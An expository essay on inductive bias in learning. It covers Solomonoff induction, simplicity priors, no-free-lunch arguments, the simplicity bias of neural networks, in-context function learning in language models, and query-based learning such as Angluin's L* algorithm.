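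Children may face the same trade-off when they learn a language. English speakers shorten "is" in "He's taller than she is", but nobody says "He is taller than she's". In *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) ask how a child could learn this restriction without being corrected. A grammar that allows the short form everywhere is simpler, and every sentence she hears conforms to it. But it assigns probability to sentences that never occur, so the sentences that do occur take more bits to encode. After she has heard enough sentences, the restriction saves more bits than it takes to state. Gold (1967) showed that a learner given only members of a set can get stuck on a guess that is too large. That result does not apply here because Hsu and colleagues assume that a random process produces the sentences, which makes the continued absence of a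 form evidence against it.

When a rule fixes every output and has no exceptions, the second part of the code is empty. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the choice between such rules then depends entirely on how one chooses to code them.

### A vote weighted by simplicity

A learner can also postpone the choice and predict by a weighted vote of all the consistent functions, in which each function has weight 2^(−*K*). For a new input, the learner adds up the weights of the functions that output 0 and of those that output 1, and predicts the output with the larger total. It then sees the right output and discards every function that gave the wrong one.

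This learner makes at most *K* mistakes on a target of complexity *K*. Whenever it makes a mistake, the functions that voted for the wrong output have at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^(−*m*) is left after *m* mistakes. The learner never discards the target, whose weight is 2^(−*K*). Therefore 2^(−*K*) ≤ 2^(−*m*), and *m* ≤ *K*.

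If the hidden function is the 24-bit rule in the sixteen-position language, the learner makes at most 24 mistakes on the 65,536 possible inputs. Counting all of the rule's descriptions lowers this limit to 19, because the rule can list its four positions in 24 different orders, and each order is a separate description with a weight of 2^(−24). A function therefore gains weight from having many descriptions as well as from having a short one. If the learner instead gave equal weight to all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ functions on these inputs, the same proof would give a limit of 65,536 mistakes, one for every input, and so would guarantee nothing.

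Unlike the PAC guarantee, this bound holds for inputs in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. But the learner must find out the correct output after every guess. The bound also does not limit when the mistakes occur, so all 19 could come after a long run of correct guesses.

A learner that gets no feedback after its sample depends much more on which inputs the sample contains. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with sixteen four-bit inputs, where the target function outputs the first bit. If the learner sees the eight inputs that begin with 0, the simplest consistent function is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which inputs it sees, the simplest consistent function is probably the target. They prove that if the learner sees a small random fraction of a large, simply described set of inputs, the simplest consistent function is wrong on at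 most about 2*K*/*m* of the rest, where *m* is the number of examples. The full bound also contains constants, which they estimate at 100 to 500 bits, so it is of little use with fewer than several hundred examples.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The vote assumes that the target determines every output exactly. The method that Solomonoff proposed in 1964 also covers sources with some randomness, and it predicts with probabilities. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. For a string *x*, let *M*(*x*) be the probability that the output begins with *x*. Hsu and colleagues describe it as the work of monkeys who type computer programs instead of plays. As a formula,

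*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, leaving out any that merely add unused bits to the end of another. If the data so far are *x*, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1. To apply this to a hidden function, one writes the sample as a single sequence, with each input followed by its output. One then adds the new input and asks for the continuation.

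Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor's total error is finite. Let μ be the probability distribution that generates the sequence. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that *M* and μ give to the next bit being 0, and square it. Hsu and colleagues state the theorem as

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) *K*(μ),

where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and the total runs over the whole infinite sequence. If *K*(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. The predictor can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on an expected 34,700 steps at most, however long the sequence runs.

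The proof resembles the one for the vote. Some of the random programs imitate μ, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) times μ(*x*), apart from a constant factor that a suitable choice of weights removes. The base-2 logarithm of μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*) is therefore at most *K*(μ). The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of relative entropies, one for each step. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another, and by a standard inequality, each term is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference at that step. Dividing by 2/ln 2 gives the bound.

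The theorem assumes that μ is computable and that the learner sees each bit after predicting it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that computability is itself an inductive assumption, and a hard one to assess because nobody knows whether nature is computable. He also gives a version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption. It scores a predictor by adding up −log₂ *p* over the sequence, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to each bit that occurred. On every sequence, whatever produced it, a weighted mixture of predictors scores at most −log₂ *w* bits worse than any member whose weight is *w*. A mixture of all computable predictors therefore does nearly as well as any of them, though on some sequences they may all do badly.

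### Dependence on the language

These lengths all depend on the choice of language. A language with a single short word for "flip when positions 2, 5, 9 and 14 all hold a 1" would favour the longer rule from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that every string has complexity 1 on some universal machine.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Machine B can run a program written for machine A if an interpreter is placed in front of it. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, the complexity of any object on B is at most *c* bits more than on A. Since *c* is the same for every object, the choice of machine makes little relative difference for very complex objects.

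For a small sample, however, the constant can matter more than everything else. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two functions if their complexities differ by less than the combined length of the interpreters in each direction. Three bits are enough to tell apart the eight functions that fit five examples in the three-bit case, and a modest change of language can put them in any order. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example in Python, where a program that prints 0s forever can be shorter than any that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second sequence has the shorter program, and the predictor may expect a 1 after ten 0s.

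Defenders of simplicity answer that the predictions of any two universal machines converge as the data accumulate. Convergence limits the total error but not when it occurs. No emerald examined before Goodman's date *t* changes the ratio between the weights of "green" and "grue". A machine that initially gives "grue" more weight therefore still does so at *t*, and the ratio shifts towards "green" only when emeralds first examined after *t* turn out to be green.

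Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using a "natural" machine, meaning one with no complex string built in, but they admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Their best criterion is a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but there is no agreement on which machine that should be. They also propose putting everything already known, up to the whole of science, before the sample, so that the data are never short. This proposal seems more useful because other objects have kept their colours through many past dates. But it helps only if the earlier data count against the rival hypotheses, and a sufficiently contrived machine can have a built-in change that no data have yet tested.

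### Uncomputability and approximation

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. But that program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

Any method that eventually learns every computable sequence is uncomputable, so a better formula would not help. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it.

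Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody can reach it, as perfect play does in chess. Several computable methods approximate the ideal. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so running for a million steps adds about 20 bits, and a program that never halts is excluded. Ordinary file compressors give an upper limit on complexity. Context-tree weighting computes an exact weighted average over a large but restricted class of predictors.

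Neth argues that someone who uses a computable approximation can't appeal to convergence to excuse an arbitrary choice of language. The ideal, uncomputable predictors converge in their predictions even if they use different languages, but two computable approximations need not.

An approximation can also be close to the ideal on average but very bad in a particular case. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected score on sequences drawn from the ideal mixture is at most η bits worse than the ideal. They show that the predictor's total squared error on a source of complexity *K* can be as large as *K* + η2^*K*, up to a constant factor. If η is 0.01 and *K* is 30, the second term is about ten million.

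Li and Teng get this result by spoiling the predictions only after one particular opening, to which the mixture gives a tiny probability *q*. Spoiling *N* predictions there adds at most *qN* bits of error on average, so a limit of η bits allows about η/*q* spoiled predictions. A source that always begins with this opening is affected by all of them, but the extra error averaged over sources, weighted by the prior, is only of order η. Li and Teng also show that if the prior changes so that no source becomes more than *C* times as likely as before, the bound grows to order log *C* + *C*η. An approximation can therefore be reliable on sources like those it was built for, but an average score won't show how well it predicts a rare one.

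### Prediction without identification

Even the ideal predictor does not identify the target function. Hsu and colleagues claim only that their learner's predictions come to match the sentences, not that it recovers the grammar behind them.

A learner can be much more confident in a rule's next prediction than in the rule having no exceptions. For example, the rule "copy position 1" on sixteen-position binary inputs has 65,536 variants with a single exception. Naming the exceptional input takes 16 bits, so if we ignore the few bits needed to say that there is an exception, each variant has 1/65,536 of the plain rule's weight. Together, the variants have as much weight as the plain rule. After 30,000 different inputs without an exception, the remaining variants still have 54 percent of that weight. Among these functions, the learner is then almost certain of the output on any particular new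 input, but it gives about a one in three chance that the rule has an exception somewhere.

Exceptions at easily described places get more weight than others. After *n* 1s in a row, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to a 0 coming next is roughly proportional to 2^(−*K*(*n*)). Rathmanner and Hutter note that this probability, though tiny, is higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093 of them.

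They answer the wider objection by saying that good decisions require only good predictions. That is reasonable for someone who will keep seeing the correct outputs and can tolerate a limited number of errors. Someone who needs the function itself can choose the simplest one that fits the examples. This choice is correct once the sample has ruled out every other function at least as simple as the target. There are finitely many of these, and each can be ruled out with one well-chosen example. But the learner has no general way to tell when its sample has ruled them all out.

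### Whether simplicity needs a simple world

Lattimore and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorem, which weights all functions equally, by taking the weights from Solomonoff's prior *M* instead, rescaled to add up to 1. With these weights, some learner does better than chance. Suppose the inputs are all strings of *n* bits and the learner has seen the outputs for all but *k* of them. If every output so far is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it guesses all 0s or all 1s, whichever has the lower expected loss under the prior, so it does no worse than a coin flip.

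The function that always gives 1 has a short program however large *n* is, so its weight stays above some fixed positive number. Any other function that gives 1 on every input seen so far can differ from it only on the *k* unseen inputs, and the total weight of these functions shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For large enough *n*, the gain on the constant function outweighs the possible loss on the others, so the expected loss falls below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the proof shows an advantage on only one function.

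This argument assumes that functions with short programs are more likely to be the target, which is the point in dispute. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the prior is "still a bias", but defend it as universal, favouring no particular kind of structure. They do show that a learner who rejects the theorem's equal weights can consistently expect to learn.

Rathmanner and Hutter try to derive the preference for simplicity from neutrality, by giving equal weight to all programs of some great length *ℓ*. A program that uses only its first *p* bits appears 2^(*ℓ* − *p*) times among the 2^*ℓ* programs, so its share is 2^(−*p*). Shorter programs therefore get more weight, which they regard as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. However, giving equal weight to functions instead leads to the no-free-lunch theorem, and the derivation gives no reason to think that the world is generated by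 choosing programs at random rather than functions. Even if the world did run random instructions, it might use a mechanism weaker than a universal computer. Some simple patterns can then be rare, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) concludes that this somewhat weakens the case for simpler hypotheses.

Solomonoff's bound does not settle whether to prefer simpler functions either, because a mixture with any other positive weights has a bound of the same form, with −log₂ of the source's weight in place of *K*. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports Sterkenburg's conclusion that such arguments for the razor amount to assuming that the source is computable.

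Some evidence suggests that the problems people study are simple. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the labels in existing datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. They added the bits for the compressed network and the decoding program to the bits needed to recover the true labels from the network's predictions. For most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so they could reject with great confidence the hypothesis that all functions are equally likely. However, people collected these datasets because they expected to find a pattern, and extending the result to new problems is another induction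 of the kind that Hume questioned.

One argument for simplicity does not assume that the target is simple. Goldblum and colleagues state a version of the PAC guarantee for a learner that fixes a simplicity prior before seeing *n* random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function of complexity *K* has an error no greater than its error rate on the sample plus

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

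With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 6 percentage points for a function of 100 bits. For one of 10,000 bits it is 59 points, which is more than the error rate of guessing. A good fit by a short function is evidence of low error whatever the target is, as it is with a small class fixed in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sterkenburg, who endorses an argument of this type as "an honest epistemic justification" for Occam's razor, but finds it unclear how the argument is relevant to decisions in general.

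The argument supports committing to a small set of favoured functions before looking at the data, but it gives no reason to choose functions that people find simple. The same formula holds for a learner that assigns its short codes to functions like "grue", and that learner is at a disadvantage only if its favoured functions fit the data less often.

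## Which functions neural networks prefer

A neural network trained on a sample ends up with one of the vast number of functions consistent with it, but nobody has written down a prior for networks as a formula, as Solomonoff did for his method. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs match the sample.

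Large networks can fit almost any sample. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an image network could perfectly fit a standard collection of small photographs even with random labels (described in Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*). The guarantees for small hypothesis classes therefore can't explain why such a network, trained on correct labels, also does well on new photographs. The explanation must lie in which functions training tends to find among those that fit the sample.

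### Measuring a prior that nobody wrote down

One way to measure a network's inductive bias is to give it random weights and see which function it computes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports this experiment for functions that map seven bits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of forty units, enough to produce any of them. The researchers drew all the weights at random, recorded the function, and repeated this 100 million times. A function's prior is the share of draws that produce it, without training on any data.

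Some functions appeared many times in the 100 million draws. If every function were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat would be about 1.5 in 10²³. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of 1 in 89, the second most common is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on.

The common functions were simple. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the team estimated complexity with the Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its complexity by this measure. The simplicity prior in the previous section has the same form, though nobody designed the network to have this preference.

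The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, which cancels the fall in their individual probabilities. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with each extra bit of complexity multiplying a function's prior by 2^(−0.9) instead of 2^(−1), functions of complexity 120 would have about a thousand times as much total weight as functions of complexity 20.

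The team could weaken the bias by making the random weights larger. Their networks used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network, large weights make the signals from two different inputs become less alike as they pass through the layers. Mingard and colleagues show that, in the limit of infinitely many layers and very large weights, the outputs behave like independent coin tosses. Every function is then equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes.

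With weights eight times as large as usual, the ten-layer network was only part of the way to this limit. Its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that the network was far more likely to produce a complex function than a simple one.

### From the prior to the trained network

Training rules out the functions that don't fit the sample. If it did only that, it would be like drawing random weights until a network fit, and each consistent function would turn up in proportion to its prior probability. Drawing weights this way would take far too long, so people use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. An earlier study by members of the team found that the two procedures reach each function with roughly the same probability across many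 datasets and network designs.

The team used this to predict the results of training. If the sample is a random half of the 128 inputs, a function that differs from the target on one input has an even chance of fitting the sample, while one that differs on ten has a chance of about 1 in 1,500. At each level of complexity, the team averaged the chances of fitting for the functions closest to the target, then multiplied this average by the level's prior weight.

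The result predicts how often training should produce a function at each level of complexity. The predictions agreed well with 1,000 training runs, across several targets and sample sizes, for both the ordinary network and the one with large weights. The team had no proof that considering only the closest functions was valid, but the predictions hardly changed whether they used one, five or fifty functions per level.

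They also measured how the error depends on the target by training each network until it fitted 64 examples and testing it on the other 64 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a sample, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on any target. The ordinary network did much better than chance on simple targets and poorly on very complex ones. The network with large weights did significantly worse on the simple targets, but its disadvantage shrank as the targets became more complex. The function that the ordinary network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the network with large weights tended to learn functions more complex than the target.

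Earlier studies found the same bias but could not change it much, so another property of networks might have explained their success. These two networks differed only in the size of their initial weights, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence that the bias explains that success.

In another test, the team discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew linearly. One would expect this from the PAC formula, because the logarithm of the number of functions in the class grows in proportion to the limit. The ordinary network's error barely changed, since it rarely chose the functions that a lower limit would have excluded.

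For photographs and handwritten digits, the team could not list the functions or calculate their chances of fitting, and could only estimate complexity roughly, from how often a small change to an image changes the network's answer. Larger initial weights again led to more complex functions and more errors. Randomizing a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the ordinary network's advantage. These results match the seven-bit results but are much weaker evidence about the prior.

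### Parity

The *parity* function gives 1 when an even number of the input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute it for inputs of any length by starting with the answer 1 and flipping it each time it reads a 1. Parity is therefore among the simplest functions when simplicity is measured by program length.

Mingard and colleagues trained the ordinary network on 16 of the 32 five-bit inputs, with parity and several other functions as targets. Three of the targets have short descriptions:

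| The output is 1 exactly when | Outputs, with the inputs in order | Performance on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| the fourth bit is 1 | 0011, eight times | good |
| the last two bits are equal | 1001, eight times | not very good |
| an even number of bits are 1 | 10010110… | worse than chance |

The network never produced the second function in 100 million random draws. That does not prove a bias against it, since 100 million uniform draws from the 4.3 billion five-bit functions would probably miss it too. There are only 65,536 four-bit functions, so the team could measure probabilities well below the uniform rate of 1 in 65,536, and some functions had priors that low.

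The failure on parity is likely due to the function's *sensitivity*, which is how often changing one input bit changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity because changing any bit changes the output. Networks with random weights tend to compute functions with low sensitivity, which give similar inputs the same output.

A learner that copies the output of the closest example has an extreme version of this bias. When the sample contains half of the five-bit inputs, about 98 percent of the unseen inputs have an example one bit away. That example always has the opposite parity, so the learner gets the parity of all these inputs wrong. The network's bias is less extreme, but it also favors the outputs of nearby examples. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others.

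When the sample contained 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, the network did learn parity. A learner that copied the closest example would still fail, so the network cannot be working that way. Its prior for parity may be low but is not zero, and the larger sample ruled out enough of the functions it would otherwise have found first. A network may therefore be able to learn a function but need far more examples than the length of the function's program would suggest.

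### Language models and short sequences

Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether these models also favour simplicity, using number sequences generated by arithmetic expressions. They designed small languages for the expressions to measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and its larger, more capable versions showed this preference more strongly.

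Training is not the only source of GPT-3's preference for simple sequences, because models of the same design with random weights also favoured them. Training can still strengthen the preference, since people write 2, 4, 6, 8 far more often than they write four arbitrary numbers.

Goldblum and colleagues also applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, treating each column as a pixel. Although the columns have no spatial arrangement for such a network to exploit, a PAC guarantee based on the size of the compressed network accounted for most of the network's accuracy. The bias that helps with photographs evidently helps with some other kinds of data too.

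### Functions inferred from a prompt

A language model can also infer a function from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Training has shaped the bias of in-context learning, so random weights reveal little about it. Researchers have to infer this bias from the model's predictions.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, using Gaussian-process regression as the standard of comparison. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over real-valued functions under which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. This covariance usually shrinks as the inputs move apart. Once some outputs are known, the usual rules for normal distributions give a prediction at any new input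 and a measure of its uncertainty.

With a single example, the prediction is the observed output multiplied by *k*(*d*)/(*k*(0) + *s*), where *d* is the distance from the example to the new input, *k* is the kernel and *s* is the noise variance. Akata and colleagues report setting both *k*(0) and *s* to 0.001. With these values, an observed output of 0.04 gives a prediction of 0.02 at the same input, because noise accounts for half of the variance.

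One unit away, the prediction is 0.012 with the *squared-exponential* kernel, which generates very smooth curves, and 0.007 with the *Matérn-½* kernel, which generates jagged ones. Both figures assume a *length scale* of 1. The length scale sets the distance over which outputs stay related, and Akata and colleagues used values of 1 and 8.

They drew functions from these kernels, added noise to the outputs, and gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights as many as 49 examples. The models' average errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of examples grew. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Models from other families varied widely. The largest Llama model only occasionally beat a rule that copies the output of the closest example, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

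Beating the copying rule is weak evidence of learning. With the reported variances, always answering 0 gives an average error of 0.036, and the copying rule cannot do better even if its example is at the same input, because both outputs contain noise. A predictor that knew the function exactly would still have an error of 0.025 because of the noise. Approaching the regression's error is more informative. In some cases the models did slightly better than the regression. This is probably due to chance or how the researchers fitted the regression, because no predictor can beat regression with the correct prior on average.

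To infer the models' biases, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable each prediction would be under different kernels. For functions of one number, the predictions were most probable under the Matérn-½ kernel, even when the functions were smooth. This suggests that the models are biased toward jagged functions, whereas earlier experiments suggest that people expect smooth ones.

But the test itself favours jagged kernels, because they make less certain predictions and so it penalizes their large misses less. Suppose a prediction is 3 units from the centre of two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The wider one gives it about eighteen times the probability density.

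Akata and colleagues checked for this problem by testing the predictions of a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel. The test wrongly favoured Matérn-½. After they corrected for the difference in uncertainty, smoother kernels fitted the language models' predictions better in some cases. Short length scales still fitted better than long ones, which is some evidence that the models are biased towards functions that vary over short distances. The evidence that they are biased towards jagged functions is much weaker.

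### What more examples add

Some rules need many examples because they contain special cases. If a special case applies to one input in a hundred, the chance that it appears among four random examples is 4 percent, rising to 92 percent with 256 examples. If it applies to one input in a thousand, the chance is 23 percent with 256 examples and 87 percent with 2,048.

In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models benefit from samples of this size. They took 693 functions from introductory programming exercises and gave 15 models from 2024 between 4 and 2,048 examples of each. The models then had to produce the exact output for ten new inputs, which were meant to be slightly harder than the examples. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, got fewer than 70 percent of the outputs right, and most models got fewer than 40 percent. The researchers had removed any function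 on which five of the models never succeeded, so the original collection would have been harder.

For most models, accuracy stopped improving at or before 256 examples. Some of the decline beyond 512 came from prompts that were too long for the models, but the earlier plateau had a different cause. More examples can only shrink the version space, so a learner that used them properly should do no worse on average. Yan and colleagues suggest that, as examples accumulate, the less informative ones draw the model's attention away from the most informative. These models are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. But the plateau shows that we can't assume a language model has used all the information in its prompt.

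### Changing the bias by training

Akata and colleagues also tried to change which functions the models favor. They trained the Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights on smooth functions, drawn from the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 8. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct outputs, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it receives a higher reward the closer its predictions are to those outputs. Both methods changed only a small set of added weights.

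On new functions, both methods brought the smaller model's errors closer to those of Gaussian-process regression. The next table gives the average log probability density of each model's predictions under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. Higher values (closer to zero) indicate a better match.

| Model and test functions | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
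|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion weights, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion weights, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion weights, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

For the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning improved the match on smooth functions but worsened it on jagged ones, while reinforcement learning improved it on both. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that supervised fine-tuning leads a model to memorize its training data, while reinforcement learning leads it to learn something more general. For the larger model, reinforcement learning improved the match only slightly, and supervised fine-tuning slightly worsened it even on smooth functions.

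All the values in the table are also very low. Predictions would have to be about 88 standard deviations from the expected value to produce an average of −3,830, so even the best-trained models are far from behaving like the smooth Gaussian process. A better match does not necessarily mean that a model's expectations have changed. When the researchers trained a Llama model, its predictions became more probable under every kernel, probably because they became less noisy. The lower errors are better evidence that training helped, but they show only that it helped on functions from the families tested.

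### What "simple" means for a network

For a network with random weights, a function is simple if a large share of the possible weights produce it. This simplicity can be expressed as a length in bits: a function with a prior probability of 1 in 89 has a length of 6.5 bits for that network, just as a 6.5-bit program would have a prior probability of 2^(−6.5).

David McAllester's version of the PAC guarantee, which Mingard and colleagues cite, works with any prior *P* fixed in advance, including this one. It replaces ln |*H*| in the formula for finite classes with ln(1/*P*(*f*)), so the limit on the error of a consistent function *f* after *m* examples is

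(ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 12 percent for a function with a prior of 1 in 89 and 33 percent for the millionth function on the same curve.

Functions that require long programs are individually rare among networks with random weights, but functions with short programs can be rare too. Parity is an example. A program can compute it by repeating one instruction for every bit of the input, so the program barely gets longer as the input grows. But few settings of a network's weights make the output depend so strongly on every bit.

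The network's measure also depends on its design, as program length depends on the programming language. Increasing the initial weights of a tanh network changes which functions are common, but doing the same to a network with ReLU units has almost no effect. ReLU units, which are more popular, replace negative numbers with zero. Training adds further preferences. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the success of large language models comes from biases other than simplicity.

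A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong function. Mingard and colleagues mention *shortcut learning*, in which a network finds a simple rule that works on the sample but fails in more general conditions. If the shortcut gives the right output on every input that the sample's source can produce, more examples from that source will never rule it out.

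## Choosing which inputs to try

A learner that chooses its own inputs can request the output for any input, instead of waiting for the source to produce an informative one. Each request is a *query*. Queries help most when the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next query.

### Two queries for a polynomial

Two inputs are enough to identify a polynomial *p* whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. The learner asks for *p*(1), then for the output at *p*(1) + 1, and writes the second answer in base *p*(1) + 1. The digits are the coefficients. For 2*x*² + 3, the answers are 5 and 75, and 75 in base 6 is 203, which gives the coefficients 2, 0 and 3. Dierckx (2023), in *An Extension of the Perplexing Polynomial Puzzle*, traces this result to a puzzle that I. B. Keene published in 2005.

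The second query has to depend on the first answer. A learner that fixed the inputs 1 and 6 in advance could not tell *x*² + 6 from 7*x*, since both give 7 at 1 and 42 at 6. A learner that chooses its second input after seeing 7 at 1 asks about 8, where the two polynomials give 70 and 56. Kun (2014), in *learning a single variable polynomial or the power of adaptive queries*, points out that no list of inputs fixed in advance, however long, works for every degree. For any list *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ of whole numbers, the product (*x* − *x*₁)···(*x* − *x*ₖ) is zero at every input on the list. Multiplying it out and separating the positive terms from the negative ones gives a difference of two polynomials with no negative coefficients, and these two polynomials agree wherever the product is zero.

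The restriction on the coefficients matters just as much. If they can be negative and have no known limit, no finite number of whole-number queries is enough, even when each depends on the earlier answers, because the target could always differ from the learner's guess by a product like the one above. Dierckx cites a result by B. Richmond that if the learner knows every coefficient lies between −*b* and *b*, a single query at 2*b* + 1 identifies the polynomial.

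So few queries are enough only because answers can be any length. The answer 75 encodes all three coefficients, one after another. When each answer is a single bit, the learner needs many more queries.

### Splitting the version space

With one-bit answers, a query divides the version space into the functions that give 0 and those that give 1, and the answer rules out one of these groups. Learners usually choose the query that makes the larger group as small as possible. A learner with a prior instead chooses the query that splits the probability most evenly between the groups. No query is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining functions, so identifying a function in a class of |*H*| functions takes at least log₂ |*H*| queries in the worst case.

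Consider the 1,048,576 functions that give 1 when *x* is at least *t*, where *x* and *t* are whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. A learner that chooses its inputs can find *t* in twenty queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, which rules out half the remaining functions. If *t* is above 0, a learner given random examples cannot be certain of it until it has seen both *t* and *t* − 1 as inputs, which takes about 1.57 million draws on average.

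A teacher who knew *t* could identify the function with those two inputs alone, but the learner needs twenty queries because it has to find them. A learner's queries must include a specifying set, so in the worst case it needs at least as many queries as the teaching dimension of the class, and often more.

The rule also shows when a query is useless. Four of the three-bit functions whose output never falls when a 0 becomes a 1 were consistent with the five examples at the start. All four give 1 on 111, so querying 111 would not rule out any of them. Querying either 101 or 110 would rule out two of the four, whatever the output.

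Some classes have no good queries. One example is the class containing "always 1" and every function that gives 0 on exactly one twenty-bit input. Each query separates only one function from all the others, so a learner may have to try every input, just as a teacher would have to show every input to identify "always 1".

The splitting rule is based only on the next query, so it does not always give the best plan, but its average number of queries is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. A more serious problem is that the learner has to know how many consistent functions give each output, and it cannot check them one by one when the class is as large as all short computer programs.

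### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987, Dana Angluin published *L\**, an algorithm that avoids this count for one important class, the finite automata. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the final state determines the output.

L* builds the machine by working out which strings lead to the same state. If two strings lead to the same state, adding the same ending to both must give the same output. L* therefore treats two strings as equivalent until it finds an ending for which their outputs differ.

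Suppose the target takes strings of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 when the number of 1s is a multiple of three, counting zero as a multiple. L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1, and gets 1, 1 and 0. The string 1 must lead to a second state, so L* also queries 10 and 11. Both give 0, the same as the string 1. L* now has a complete two-state machine, which outputs 1 only for strings with no 1s.

This guess is wrong, but it agrees with every answer so far. L* depends on someone who knows the target to check the guess and supply a string on which it fails. Suppose this *counterexample* is 111, for which the target gives 1. L* adds the beginnings of 111 to its list and finds that the strings 1 and 11, which it had treated as equivalent, give different outputs when another 1 follows.

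| String | Output | Output with another 1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

There are three different rows, so the new machine has three states, and it is correct for strings of every length. L* has used fourteen strings in all, including the counterexample.

L* finds parity even faster. If the target gives 1 when the number of 1s is even, the outputs for the first five strings determine the right machine. The neural network in the previous section did worse than chance on parity after training on half of the five-bit inputs. L* has the advantage of choosing its strings, but it also has a very different inductive bias, towards machines with few states.

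Each counterexample leads to a machine with at least one more state. If the smallest correct machine has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong guesses. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to *mn*², where *m* is the length of the longest counterexample.

Without counterexamples there is no such guarantee. A machine that works like a combination lock, outputting 1 only for one secret string of twenty bits, needs just 22 states. But every other string gives 0, so a learner that can only make queries may have to try more than a million strings. The only counterexample to the guess "always 0" is the secret string itself, so whoever supplies it spares the learner that search.

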